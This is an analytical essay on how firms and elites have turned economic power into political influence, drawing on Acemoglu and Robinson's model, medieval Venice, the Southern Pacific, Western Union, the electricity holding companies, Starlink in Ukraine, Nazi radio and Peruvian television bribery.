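A company that captures a regulator can still lose its influence at the next election. Its position would be safer if it could influence the election, or the rules about who may vote, who may stand and what a majority may change. Few rich groups have managed this. Those that did either spent enough to cancel out rules that favoured their opponents, or held office themselves and rewrote the rules.

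### How an elite can cancel out the vote

An elite that loses political power under the law can spend more to keep it in practice. In the 2008 version of their paper on persistent elites, Acemoglu and Robinson work out how much of the lost power this spending can offset.

In their model, a small elite and a large population of workers compete for control in every period. The winner decides whether wages are competitive or held down, and whether the country will be a democracy in the next period. The elite's power comes from what its members spend on lobbying, bribes or armed gangs. The workers' power depends on how well they organise in that period, which nobody can predict, and democracy adds a fixed amount to it because they have more votes.

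The workers spend nothing because each of them has far less at stake than each landowner. The consumers who lost to Olson's five firms were in the same position.

Suppose there are 100 landowners, and $1 million buys one unit of power. Under dictatorship each landowner spends $2 million, which makes 200 units. Democracy then gives the workers a bonus of 50. Winning is worth as much to the landowners as before, and power costs the same, so if it paid to reach 200 units against workers without votes, it pays to reach 250 against workers with them. Each landowner now spends $2.5 million, and the elite gets its way exactly as often as it did under dictatorship. In general, democracy costs each member of the elite an extra

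η / (φM)

where η (eta) is the workers' bonus from voting, φ (phi) is the power that one unit of money buys, and M is the number of people in the elite.

Strengthening the vote a little can backfire. A larger η makes democracy more expensive for the elite in every future period, so its members spend more to avoid it and win more often. A patient elite also spends more on politics, because it gives more weight to the later payoff. In Przeworski's model, patience instead led parties to follow the rules, because they could wait for another election.

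In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a captured democracy is one where elections continue but the elite often controls wages. It arises when they assume that abolishing elections takes more power than dictating wages. The elite then gets its preferred wages more often under democracy than under dictatorship, because the chance of ending democracy gives it more reason to spend money on gaining power. This result depends on a technical assumption about how the workers' strength varies. Without it, the elite may control wages no more often than under dictatorship. Workers may still prefer to keep voting if it brings them other things, such as public services.

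The elite recovers everything it lost only if money is as effective under democracy as under dictatorship and each extra unit of power costs no more than the last. If police break up the landowners' gangs, or a secret ballot stops landlords from checking how their tenants voted, money becomes less effective under democracy (φ falls) and the elite recovers only part of its power. The elite also spends less when it has less to gain, for instance because underpaid workers can easily move to another employer. If the bonus from voting is large enough, the elite may give up, and democracy then becomes permanent. Even with a large bonus, the outcome can depend on what everyone expects.

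Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that political reform works best alongside economic reform. They contrast the US South after 1865, where the planters kept their land, with England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and also abolished old privileges and trading monopolies. Two examples can only illustrate the model. The model also leaves out unions and mass parties, which have paid for much of politics since the late nineteenth century, so it probably makes elites look harder to beat than they are.

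### Venice closes its council

The richest merchants of medieval Venice sat in the body that made the law, so they had no need to work around it. Puga and Trefler argue in *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014) that long-distance trade first opened the city's politics and later closed them.

Venice's ruler was called the doge. Between 810 and 1032, every doge was related to another doge, and most came from three dynasties. Trade with the eastern Mediterranean then made many new families rich. Endorsing the doge's official documents was a sign of social standing, and the number of people who did so rose from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982. On average, 59 percent of the legible names belonged to families that no earlier Venetian document mentions. In 1032 a silk merchant became doge, and from then on doges could not appoint their successors. After a failed naval expedition in 1172,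 a mob killed the doge, and leading merchants set up an elected parliament, the Great Council. Within twenty years the doge could do almost nothing without his councillors' approval.

Poorer men could join this trade through a contract called the *colleganza*. An investor who stayed in Venice put up the money and took the loss if the voyage failed. A merchant who travelled with the goods contributed no money but typically received a quarter of the profit. A voyage could return over 100 percent, so a poor merchant could become rich after a few lucky voyages.

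Established families began to lose council seats to new families. Puga and Trefler collected 8,178 names from the council's surviving membership lists for 1261 to 1296 and grouped them by family. In the first three sessions on record, 21 families held half the seats and 162 families held all of them. By the mid-1290s, 47 of those 162 families had no seats, and 50 new families held 13 percent of the seats. The Falier family, which had produced two doges, fell from 6th to 17th place by number of seats. The Caroso family, which had held no seats, rose to 28th.

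The old families responded by trying to restrict membership of the council. Four motions failed between 1286 and 1296, but one passed on 28 February 1297. Anyone who had served in the previous four years could now return with the support of just 12 members of the Council of Forty, a smaller body that powerful old families controlled. Outsiders faced much higher barriers. Later laws tightened the restriction, and from 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had sat in the council could join. Before the closure, about 1.2 percent of families dropped out of the council each year. Afterwards, the rate was roughly a ninth of that.

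While it was closing, the council more than doubled in size, from an average of 415 members to around 950. Puga and Trefler explain the expansion as a way to avoid a revolution. Shutting people out of trade would hurt many more Venetians than shutting them out of politics had, and the old families were too weak to impose the ban alone. They therefore gave many of the newly rich a hereditary seat and a share of the profits. By the early 1330s the enlarged council had barred commoners from the most lucrative long-distance trade.

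The old families used force too. In 1300 the authorities executed a commoner named Boccono and 11 associates who had entered the council chamber, apparently to murder some of its members. An armed revolt in 1310 failed partly because a storm kept two groups of rebels from coordinating. The council then created the Council of Ten, a security body with secret membership and, later, its own police.

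Historians disagree about the causes of the revolts, which one attributes to personal motives and another to rivalry between clans. We can't tell from the membership lists why councillors voted as they did, but the lists make it hard to believe that the old families acted because they felt secure. Like Myanmar's generals in 2021, they may have acted because they thought they might later be unable to.

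### The railroad that ran California

For about three decades, critics of the Southern Pacific Railroad saw little difference between its influence over California's legislature and formal control. Leland Stanford, one of the company's four main owners, had been both governor and president of a railroad in the early 1860s. By the 1880s, the four owners controlled most of the track in the state. Because state legislatures chose US senators at the time, influence over California's legislature also helped the railroad in Washington. The legislature elected Stanford to the Senate in 1885.

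Much of this influence cost the company very little. A free pass for a legislator, judge or newspaper editor added almost nothing to the cost of running the train, but it was worth a good deal to the recipient. California's 1879 constitution required officials who accepted a pass to forfeit their office, yet the practice continued. The same constitution created an elected commission to control railroad rates, and a legislative committee later concluded that two of the commission's first three members had profited from dealings with the company.

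Railroads also paid politicians more directly. In the late 1860s Oakes Ames, a congressman and a leading investor in the Union Pacific, sold shares in its construction company, Crédit Mobilier, to other members of Congress for far less than the shares were worth. In California, party conventions chose candidates, so a company could influence an election by winning over a few hundred delegates. Abe Ruef, the political boss of San Francisco, later said that the Southern Pacific's chief lawyer had paid him $14,000 for his delegates' support at the 1906 Republican convention.

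Reformers made political influence more expensive to buy. A 1909 law weakened the party conventions by letting voters choose candidates in primaries. Hiram Johnson won the governorship in 1910 by promising to kick the Southern Pacific out of politics, and in October 1911 voters approved 22 of 23 constitutional amendments. The approved amendments gave women the vote, strengthened the railroad commission, and let citizens propose laws, reject them and remove officials by popular vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the reforms lowered φ, the amount of influence that each dollar buys. The $14,000 that once secured a city's delegates would hardly influence an electorate that had nearly doubled.

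The Southern Pacific was probably never as powerful as Johnson's supporters claimed. The historian Richard Orsi argued in *Sunset Limited* (2005) that its reputation as an all-controlling "octopus" was exaggerated. In the 1890s the company fought hard for a federal harbour for Los Angeles at Santa Monica, where it owned the approaches, but the government chose San Pedro. By then a rival railway had reached southern California. In 1906 Congress banned most free passes on interstate railways, in the same act that strengthened the Interstate Commerce Commission. The 1911 reforms therefore ended a political machine that was already weakened.

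In *AI’s railroad to corruption* (November 2026), the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman fears that AI could bring back the politics of this period. He cites an estimate that American spending on data centres from 2025 to 2032 will equal 3.63 percent of GDP a year, compared with 2.24 percent for railroads between 1870 and 1890. Only very wealthy companies can build at this scale. He adds that railroad owners could make land valuable or worthless by deciding where to lay track, and expects AI companies to have a similar hidden influence over people's choices.

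AI companies closely resemble the railways in their costs and in what they want from government. Railways depended on land grants and favourable rates, and AI companies want governments to let them train models on other people's work. The two are less similar in how much their customers depend on them. Many Californian farmers had only one railway that could take their wheat to market, whereas businesses can still choose between several companies' AI models. The spending figures measure how much investors are willing to risk, which is a poor guide to how much political influence they will get.

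### Buying laws after communism

The best attempt to measure how often firms buy laws is *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000), which used a 1999 survey of firms in 22 countries in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It distinguishes state capture, in which firms pay officials to shape laws and decrees, from everyday bribery over how officials apply them. Managers reported how much their business suffered from practices such as the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees and court decisions. On average across these questions, 41 percent of firms in Azerbaijan and 32 percent in Russia reported a significant effect, compared with 7 percent in Hungary and Slovenia.

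Paying for laws seemed to help the firms that did it. In countries where capture was common, firms that engaged in it grew faster than others, but business as a whole grew more slowly than in countries where capture was rare. Hellman and colleagues found that newer private firms turned to capture more often than the largest old companies, partly to buy the secure property rights that the state failed to provide for everyone. The old companies had inherited their connections from the communist period and could influence officials without paying.

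These figures measure what managers believed, and managers hear more about corruption where newspapers are free to report it. A low score can also be misleading. Only 8 percent of firms in Belarus and 6 percent in Uzbekistan reported a significant effect, but both countries were dictatorships, where a firm may have had little chance of buying a law that the president opposed.

Events in Russia soon showed what a president could do to such firms. In the mid-1990s, a few bankers bought oil and metals companies cheaply from the government and then helped finance Boris Yeltsin's re-election. Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* quotes Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, telling business leaders in July 2000 that "you have yourselves formed this very state". Over the next few years, two of the most powerful businessmen lost their television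 stations and left the country, and Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest man, went to prison. These businessmen had bought laws and helped win an election, but they did not control the prosecutors or the police.

### Do mergers lead to more lobbying?

The economist Luigi Zingales argued in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) that firms with more market power have both more ability and more need to gain political power. A monopolist has large profits to spend on politics, and it also has more to lose if the government lets in competitors. Zingales feared a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that came to rule Florence, in which firms use money to gain political power and then use that power to make more money.

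Mergers offer a way to test part of this argument. Suppose an industry has five equal firms, and each dollar of lobbying raises the industry's total profit by $3. A firm that spends a dollar gets back only 60 cents, because its rivals receive the rest, so no firm lobbies. If two of them merge, the new firm gets back $1.20 and starts lobbying. A merger could also reduce lobbying if the two firms had been lobbying against each other, since they would no longer have a reason to.

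In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) combined American data on mergers, lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. They found large and persistent increases in lobbying by individual firms and industry associations after mergers. Mergers also affected firms' decisions to hire their first in-house lobbyists or set up their first campaign fund. The evidence that mergers raised campaign contributions was weaker.

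This supports the part of Zingales's circle in which market power leads to political spending. It doesn't show that the additional lobbying changed any laws, or that such changes made the firms more dominant. Expecting a fight over regulation may also lead firms both to merge and to lobby more, although the study used two research designs to reduce such problems.

### Does policy follow the rich?

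In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page looked for the influence of wealth on policy by examining 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. The government adopted about 18 percent of changes when only a fifth of affluent people supported them, and about 45 percent when four fifths did. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of the average citizen made almost no difference, and many newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

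Critics pointed out that the rich and the middle class usually want the same thing. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reported in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that if the two groups mostly agree, the middle class will usually get what it wants even if politicians listen only to the rich.

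Gilens replied that getting what you want by coincidence isn't influence, because it lasts only as long as the rich happen to agree with you. He was right about that, but the groups really disagreed so rarely that it is difficult to say how much influence each had. "Affluent" in this study also meant someone at the 90th percentile of income, such as a successful dentist, so the data provide very little evidence about billionaires or dominant companies.

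### Why is there so little money in politics?

If money could buy control of a government, we would expect companies to spend far more on politics than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder revisited it with more recent figures in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). American defence firms and their employees gave candidates and parties about $13 million in 2000, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement that year. Few corporate campaign funds gave candidates as much as the law allowed. In about three quarters of the earlier studies the researchers reviewed, contributions had no significant effect on how legislators voted, or had the opposite effect to the one expected. The researchers concluded that most people give to campaigns because they enjoy taking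 part in politics.

Companies spend more on lobbying than on campaign contributions, and some of the returns look very large. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz estimated in 2009 that companies that lobbied for a temporary tax break on foreign profits saved $220 for every dollar they spent. But that campaign succeeded, so a company can't use its average return to predict what another dollar of lobbying would earn.

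Low spending could also mean that influence is cheap. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan argued in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013) that an interest group can threaten to fund a politician's opponent. If the politician gives in, the group never has to spend the money, and the threat doesn't appear in the accounts. Free riding would also keep spending low, as in the example of the five firms. If free riding is the explanation, spending would rise as an industry became more concentrated, so low spending in the past is little reassurance.

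Firms also lobby against one another, as railways and truck owners did over weight limits. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found almost no relationship between a side's resources and its chance of winning. Wealthy groups often opposed one another, and policy on most issues had not changed after four years. This resistance to change makes it harder for firms to win new favours, but it also protects advantages already written into law. Rivalry between firms offers less protection when all the large firms in an industry want the same thing.

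Voters are the other obstacle to turning economic power into political control. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins on technical questions that few people follow, and often loses once the public starts to care. Open support from an unpopular industry can hurt a candidate. According to Dayen's *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (2026), some AI tycoons were holding back their political spending in the autumn of 2026 for this reason.

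California introduced direct votes on laws to break the Southern Pacific railroad's political power, but companies have since used them to seek rules in their own favor, with mixed results. In 2010 the electricity company PG&E spent about $46 million on a measure that would have required a two-thirds local vote before a town could set up a competing public utility. Voters rejected it, although its opponents had less than one percent of that money. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent around $200 million on a measure that let them treat their drivers as contractors. About 59 percent of voters approved the measure, which also required seven eighths of the legislature to agree to most amendments.

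## What happened when one company controlled a network that others depended on?

The companies that paid for ballot campaigns in California still had to win over voters. A company that owns a network may have other options, such as raising one customer's price, refusing service or reading what customers send. The Southern Pacific had some of this power over farmers who had no other railway. Western Union had some over newspapers, the electricity holding companies over households, and SpaceX over an army at war.

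### Western Union and the election of 1876

In 1866 Western Union absorbed its two largest rivals and became the first company to dominate a communications network across the United States. It was allied with the Associated Press (AP), a group of newspaper associations whose members shared reports. Western Union carried AP news cheaply and sold no news of its own. In return, AP newspapers gave it their business and refused to support competing telegraph lines. A newspaper outside this alliance could hardly print distant news on the day it happened.

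In 1869 Henry George, later a famous economist, set up a separate news service for the *San Francisco Herald* because the Associated Press (AP) had refused to supply the paper. Western Union then raised the *Herald*'s rates and lowered the AP's, and the paper soon failed.

Both organisations leaned Republican in the presidential election of 1876. William Henry Smith, who ran the AP's western branch, was an old friend of the Republican candidate, Rutherford Hayes. Smith helped him win the nomination, and Hayes later made him customs collector in Chicago. Democrats complained of a "Hayessociated Press". Nobody can measure how many votes friendly coverage won Hayes, but he still lost the popular vote. The Democrat, Samuel Tilden, got 51 percent to Hayes's 48, according to HarpWeek, a history site based on the magazine *Harper's Weekly*. But Tilden was one electoral vote short of a majority,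 and 20 electoral votes were in dispute.

The telegraph mattered a great deal on election night, but Republicans didn't need a friendly telegraph company to learn of the Democrats' doubts. Democratic party chairmen asked *The New York Times*, then a Republican paper, for its estimate of Tilden's electoral votes, and its managing editor, John Reid, concluded that the Democrats weren't sure they had won. Shortly after six in the morning, according to the historian Ari Hoogenboom, Reid hurried to Republican headquarters with the news that AP dispatches gave Florida and Oregon to Hayes. Republicans then telegraphed their allies in the disputed states to hold firm.

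The more serious allegation is that Western Union secretly let the Hayes campaign read Democrats' telegrams. Tim Wu's *The Master Switch* (2010) popularized this story. The allegation is plausible because clerks had to read every message to send it, the company kept copies, and its president, William Orton, was a Republican. But the best-documented leak of Democratic telegrams happened later and in a different way.

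Soon after the election, Congress demanded the telegrams that politicians had sent about the disputed states. Orton objected that customers expected privacy, but the House of Representatives held one of his managers in contempt and the company gave in. Many of the telegrams went to a Republican-controlled Senate committee. Somebody kept several hundred coded Democratic telegrams, which reached the *New York Tribune*, another Republican paper. The *Tribune* deciphered and published them in 1878, when Hayes had been president for more than a year. According to American Heritage, they showed that Democrats had also tried to bribe the canvassing boards, the state panels that could throw out a county's votes.

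Western Union burned most of the other telegrams after Congress returned them, so historians can't compare the two parties' messages or find out who read them during the dispute. House Democrats set up their own investigation, the Potter Committee, in 1878. American Heritage reports that the committee found nothing of substance to connect Hayes with any irregularity and did more damage to Tilden's reputation. This leaves the story of a secret arrangement during the campaign much less certain than its popularity suggests, though it doesn't clear Western Union.

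Even if the story is true, the telegrams probably didn't decide the outcome. Congress gave the dispute to a commission of fifteen. Democrats were counting on one member, but according to HarpWeek's *Third-Party Nominations*, he resigned from the commission after Democrats in Illinois elected him to the Senate, apparently hoping he would favour Tilden. A Republican replaced him, and the commission awarded every disputed vote to Hayes by eight to seven.

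Congress considered dozens of bills to create a public telegraph or regulate the private one, but for more than thirty years it passed none that seriously threatened Western Union. A greater challenge came from the financier Jay Gould, who built a competing network and used it to take control of Western Union in 1881, but the monopoly survived under him. Congress did not put telegraph companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission until 1910, when the telephone was already taking their customers. The AP's restrictive membership rules lasted until 1945, when the Supreme Court held that they broke antitrust law.

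### The electricity holding companies

By the 1920s, a single private company supplied the electricity in most American towns, since a second set of wires would have been wasteful. A household that disliked the company could only use oil lamps or move. State commissions regulated the local company's prices. But that company often belonged to a holding company, a firm whose main business is owning shares in other firms, and that holding company might belong to another in a different state.

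Stacking companies in this way let a few people control a great deal with little money. Suppose a local electricity company is worth $100 million, half of it raised from bonds and non-voting shares and half from voting shares. Holding company A can control it by buying half of the voting shares for $25 million. If A raises that $25 million in the same way, holding company B can control both A and the electricity company for $6.25 million.

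| Company | Total value | Voting shares | Cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local electricity company | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| Holding company A | $25 million | $12.5 million | $6.25 million |
| Holding company B | $6.25 million | $3.125 million | $1.56 million |

Each company in the stack divides the cost of control by four, so with three companies, someone with $1.56 million controls a local company worth $100 million. In practice, promoters often needed less than half of the votes, because the other shareholders were scattered and seldom voted together.

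The same structure magnified profits and losses. If the local company earns $6 million a year, and each company pays 5 percent on its bonds and non-voting shares, B's voting shareholders earn 13 percent. If the local company's earnings fall to $4 million, it and A can still pay everything they owe, but B receives only about $62,000 from A and owes about $156,000. The owners at the top therefore had a strong reason to take money out of the companies below, for example by charging them inflated fees for engineering or management, which customers paid for in their electricity bills.

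By 1932 eight holding companies controlled about 73 percent of the privately owned electricity industry. State commissions had no authority over an owner in another state. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that they also couldn't regulate the price of power sold across state lines, even though nobody else regulated it at the time.

Samuel Insull of Chicago, who controlled one of the largest groups, intervened in politics more directly than most. In 1926 he gave at least $125,000 to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, chairman of the Illinois commission that regulated Insull's companies. Smith won, but the Senate refused to seat him.

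The industry's publicity campaign was larger and harder to see. In 1928 the Senate ordered an investigation, and the companies successfully lobbied for the FTC to run it instead of a Senate committee, expecting the FTC to be gentler. But the FTC spent seven years on the inquiry and published dozens of volumes of evidence. It found that the industry's trade association and its state committees had supplied newspapers with ready-made articles, paid professors, and pressed schools to drop textbooks favorable to public ownership. The association's director had told members not to worry about the expense, because the public would pay it.

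Insull's group collapsed in 1932, and hundreds of thousands of small investors lost money. Three years later President Franklin Roosevelt backed a bill to break up the holding companies. Congress received hundreds of thousands of telegrams against it. Denis Driscoll, a congressman from Pennsylvania, became suspicious when he got more than 800 from the small town of Warren, many from people whose surnames began with the first few letters of the alphabet. A Senate committee under Hugo Black found that agents of one holding company, Associated Gas and Electric, had copied names from a city directory. A teenage telegraph messenger testified that he had collected signatures for three cents each.

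The campaign nearly worked. The Senate kept the bill's compulsory break-up clause by a single vote, but the House rejected the clause. After Black's hearings, the two chambers agreed on a compromise that was still severe. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 made holding companies register with the SEC, which could examine their finances and the fees they charged. In most cases, each group had to shrink to one connected regional system, with no more than two layers of holding companies above the local utility.

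Most of the large groups refused to register and went to court. The Supreme Court upheld the registration rule in 1938 and the break-up rule in 1946. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Congress did not repeal the act until 2005.

The government had advantages that it can't always expect. The Depression had made the companies unpopular, and Roosevelt's party had huge majorities in Congress. The break-up also didn't endanger the electricity supply, because the SEC changed who owned the shares while the same engineers ran the same power stations. The companies therefore couldn't credibly threaten a blackout.

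### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk runs, sells internet access through thousands of its own satellites. It began sending terminals to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and Ukraine's army soon relied on them. Ravid (2026) explains in *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* that the army now uses two services. The commercial one, Starlink, supports battlefield communications and supplies. The military version, Starshield, which Ukraine gets through an agreement with the US government, lets soldiers steer reconnaissance drones and intercept Russian attack drones.

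In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had cut Starlink service to part of the front during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the autumn of 2022. Three people familiar with the order said he told a senior engineer in California to end coverage in areas including Kherson (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). According to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*, troops lost contact with one another, drones went blind, and an attempt to encircle Russian forces failed. Ukraine retook the area anyway. Musk reportedly feared that Russia would respond to a Ukrainian advance with nuclear weapons. He had earlier denied cutting Ukraine off (Mishchenko, *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022*, 2025), and a SpaceX spokesperson called the Reuters report inaccurate.

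People often confuse the Kherson case with a dispute over Crimea from the same month. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage in Crimea to stop a Ukrainian naval drone attack. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused a request to enable it. Musk later said that US sanctions forbade service there without special permission, according to Snopes (2023). Refusing to extend service is different from withdrawing it during a battle, but in both cases a businessman decided how far a foreign army could attack. In the Kherson case, Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations, according to Daily Asian Age (2025), so the US government may not have known any more than Ukraine did.

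SpaceX's control later helped Ukraine. Russian units were using Starlink terminals to guide drones against trucks on an important supply road. In early 2026 SpaceX imposed a speed limit so that terminals on fast-moving drones would lose their connection. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield's protocols.

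On 14 October 2026 Ukraine's own Starshield terminals began to cut out at speeds above 160 kilometres per hour. The threshold then fell to between 60 and 80 before rising again. Ukraine regained full use ten days later, when its defence minister reported stable connections at more than 400 kilometres per hour, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink*.

Nobody has publicly established who ordered the limits on Ukraine's use of Starshield. The Reuters report *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites two US officials and a Western official who traced the order to the White House. President Donald Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop its attacks on Russian refineries, and he blamed those attacks for high energy prices before the November midterm elections. h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield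 for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) reports that a senior US official denied the president had ever made such a request, and that the White House called the problem a "technical malfunction". Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limits came from the military and ultimately the president. But CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cites people familiar with the matter who said Musk himself made the decision.

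The limits returned in November. A Ukrainian official told Ravid that they affected 10 percent of missions on the first day and 50 percent on the second, and that every mission failed on the third. SpaceX denied making any changes, as UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Says 100% of Missions Are Failing Under Starshield Restrictions* notes. Senior Ukrainian officials suspected that Washington wanted to put pressure on Kyiv during talks with Russia, according to a *Financial Times* report that The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* relays. On 24 November President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the limits still applied over territory that Russia occupied. In early December Musk said that he had restricted only the commercial service, and NATO couldn't tell who was responsible, Vivdych (2026) writes in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*

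Confusion over who gave the order weakens Ukraine's position further. If the White House gave it, Ukraine might get its service back by sparing the refineries or winning support in Congress. If Musk gave it, Ukraine needs to persuade him, and concessions to Washington may achieve nothing. Publicity can put pressure on either. Zelensky credited it with restoring the service in October, but the effect lasted less than three weeks. Ukraine also has a deadline, since its Starshield contract with the US government expires in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026).

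Governments have announced many alternatives and built few. Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, describes the main ones:

- **OneWeb**, a Franco-British network, already has more than 600 satellites. Its terminals cost as much as $10,000, and even the new portable military model weighs about nine kilograms.
- **IRIS²**, the European Union's planned network of 348 satellites, isn't due to launch any before 2029.
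- **OBRIA NANO**, the first satellite of a planned Ukrainian network, reached orbit in October 2026.
- **ICEYE and Nokia**, two Finnish companies, agreed with Ukraine's defence ministry that month to explore another network. They expect to launch their first satellites in 2028.

Canada is also paying for a network, Telesat Lightspeed, under a contract worth 2.3 billion Canadian dollars. Krištopaitytė (2026) suggests in *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* that it might serve as a backup for Ukraine. Tucker and Lawrence (2026) report in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that Ukrainian units are improvising and several NATO countries want their own systems. But SpaceX also dominates satellite launches. A SpaceX rocket carried the Ukrainian satellite, and OneWeb has booked another to launch 32 replacement satellites.

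### What gave these companies leverage?

A network's owner is in a stronger position if users have no substitute, if the owner can cut off one user without disrupting service for the rest, and if the owner can see what passes through the network.

| | Substitute | Cutting off one user | Sight of what passes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Union | Smaller rival lines, or slow mail | Easy, through prices | Clerks read every message |
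| Holding companies | None for most households | Hard, because local companies had a duty to serve | Only how much power each customer used |
| Starlink | None as fast and portable | Easy, by area, terminal or speed | Where terminals are and how much data they send, though encryption can hide the content |

Electricity companies had the most captive customers because their product had no substitute, but this helped them surprisingly little outside their own business. They couldn't cut off a hostile congressman's power or learn his plans through their wires. They had to rely on donations, publicity and forged telegrams, which any rich industry could have bought.

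The other two companies had much more power because they could cut service selectively. Western Union could ruin one newspaper while continuing to serve the rest, and whoever controls Starshield can disable fast drones without silencing the Ukrainian army. A partial cut is easier to use than a total one because it does less harm to the owner and to bystanders, and can be passed off as a technical fault. The owner can also lift it in stages, which makes it a better bargaining tool.

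Being able to see the traffic is the hardest source of leverage to assess, because a company that uses it well leaves no trace. In the American cases, the clearest evidence is of the government exploiting it. Congress forced Western Union to hand over the telegrams of 1876, and in 1935 Black's investigators collected so many telegrams from the company that courts objected.

None of these companies took over a government, and the American state usually won once it chose to act, though it often took a long time to do so. Congress did not regulate the telegraph until 44 years after the 1866 mergers. The electricity groups kept most of their holdings for a decade after the 1935 act while they fought it in court. These cases are famous because somebody investigated them, so they may make network owners look weaker than they are.

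Ukraine can't wait that long, and it has no authority over SpaceX. The United States does, and it has even more influence as a customer, since the Pentagon has spent billions of dollars on Starlink and Starshield. If the officials who blamed the White House were right, that power didn't protect Ukraine, because the government best able to restrain SpaceX wanted the service cut.

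## What happened when a government controlled the technology?

A government that controls a technology can combine it with powers that no company has. SpaceX could disconnect Ukrainian drones, but it couldn't arrest a general or dismiss a civil servant, as a government can. Radio, television, a voter database and facial recognition all gave governments ways to persuade, watch or punish their own citizens. The atomic bomb gave American presidents enormous destructive power, but it was almost useless against their opponents at home.

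### German radio before and after Hitler

Germany's radio stations broadcast under government supervision from the 1920s, and at first they carried little politics. From 1929 the governments of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that followed the First World War, added political news that favoured them and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. By the start of 1933 a little over four million households, roughly one in four, had a radio licence.

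*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares voting in areas with strong and weak radio signals. Comparing people who bought radios with people who didn't would prove little, because the two groups differ in other ways. Reception depends on a transmitter's power and distance and on the hills in between, which have little to do with politics once researchers allow for things like town size. If broadcasts influenced voting, areas with good reception should have started to vote differently when the content changed.

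While radio news favoured the Weimar Republic, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations broadcast Nazi propaganda during the five-week campaign for the last competitive election, and radio helped the Nazis.

The Nazi Party's vote rose from 33.1 percent in November 1932 to 43.9 percent in March 1933. Radio can explain only part of this increase, because stormtroopers were attacking the party's opponents and the government had suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire. Comparing areas with different radio reception can still measure radio's effect, as long as the violence wasn't worse where reception was better.

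Later broadcasts helped the Nazis recruit party members and encouraged ordinary Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic propaganda worked best where anti-Semitism had a long history, and backfired where anti-Semitism had historically been weak.

In 1932 the government of Franz von Papen, which contained no Nazis, put Germany's regional radio stations under full state ownership and tighter central control. When Hitler became chancellor in 1933, he could therefore change what millions of people heard without buying a station or passing a law. The Weimar governments may still have been right to control radio, since their broadcasts slowed the Nazis down for a while. A more open system might have protected the republic better in 1933, but it would also have let Hitler broadcast sooner.

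### What television cost in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, intelligence chief to Peru's 1990s president Alberto Fujimori, in effect bought control of the main private television channels. He bribed politicians, judges and media owners, made many of them sign receipts, and filmed the meetings so that anyone who betrayed him would also expose themselves. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to compare what it cost to disable each check on the government between 1998 and 2000, when Montesinos was trying to secure Fujimori a third term.

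| Whom he bribed | Total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Under $300,000 | 10 of 69 opposition members of Congress |
| Judges | About $250,000, partly a guess | 3 of 5 Supreme Court judges |
| Television owners | Over $3 million | Every widely watched private channel |

The largest channel received $1.5 million a month. Another sold control of its news for $500,000 a month. Its contract let Montesinos review each day's news before broadcast and barred the channel from mentioning election candidates without his written approval.

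McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. But some of the price difference between television channels and politicians came from bargaining. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. With 69 opposition members to choose from, Montesinos could refuse anyone who asked too much. He paid 12 of them to change parties and another five to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. He had to reach a deal with each popular channel, because any one of them could broadcast what he was paying the others to hide.

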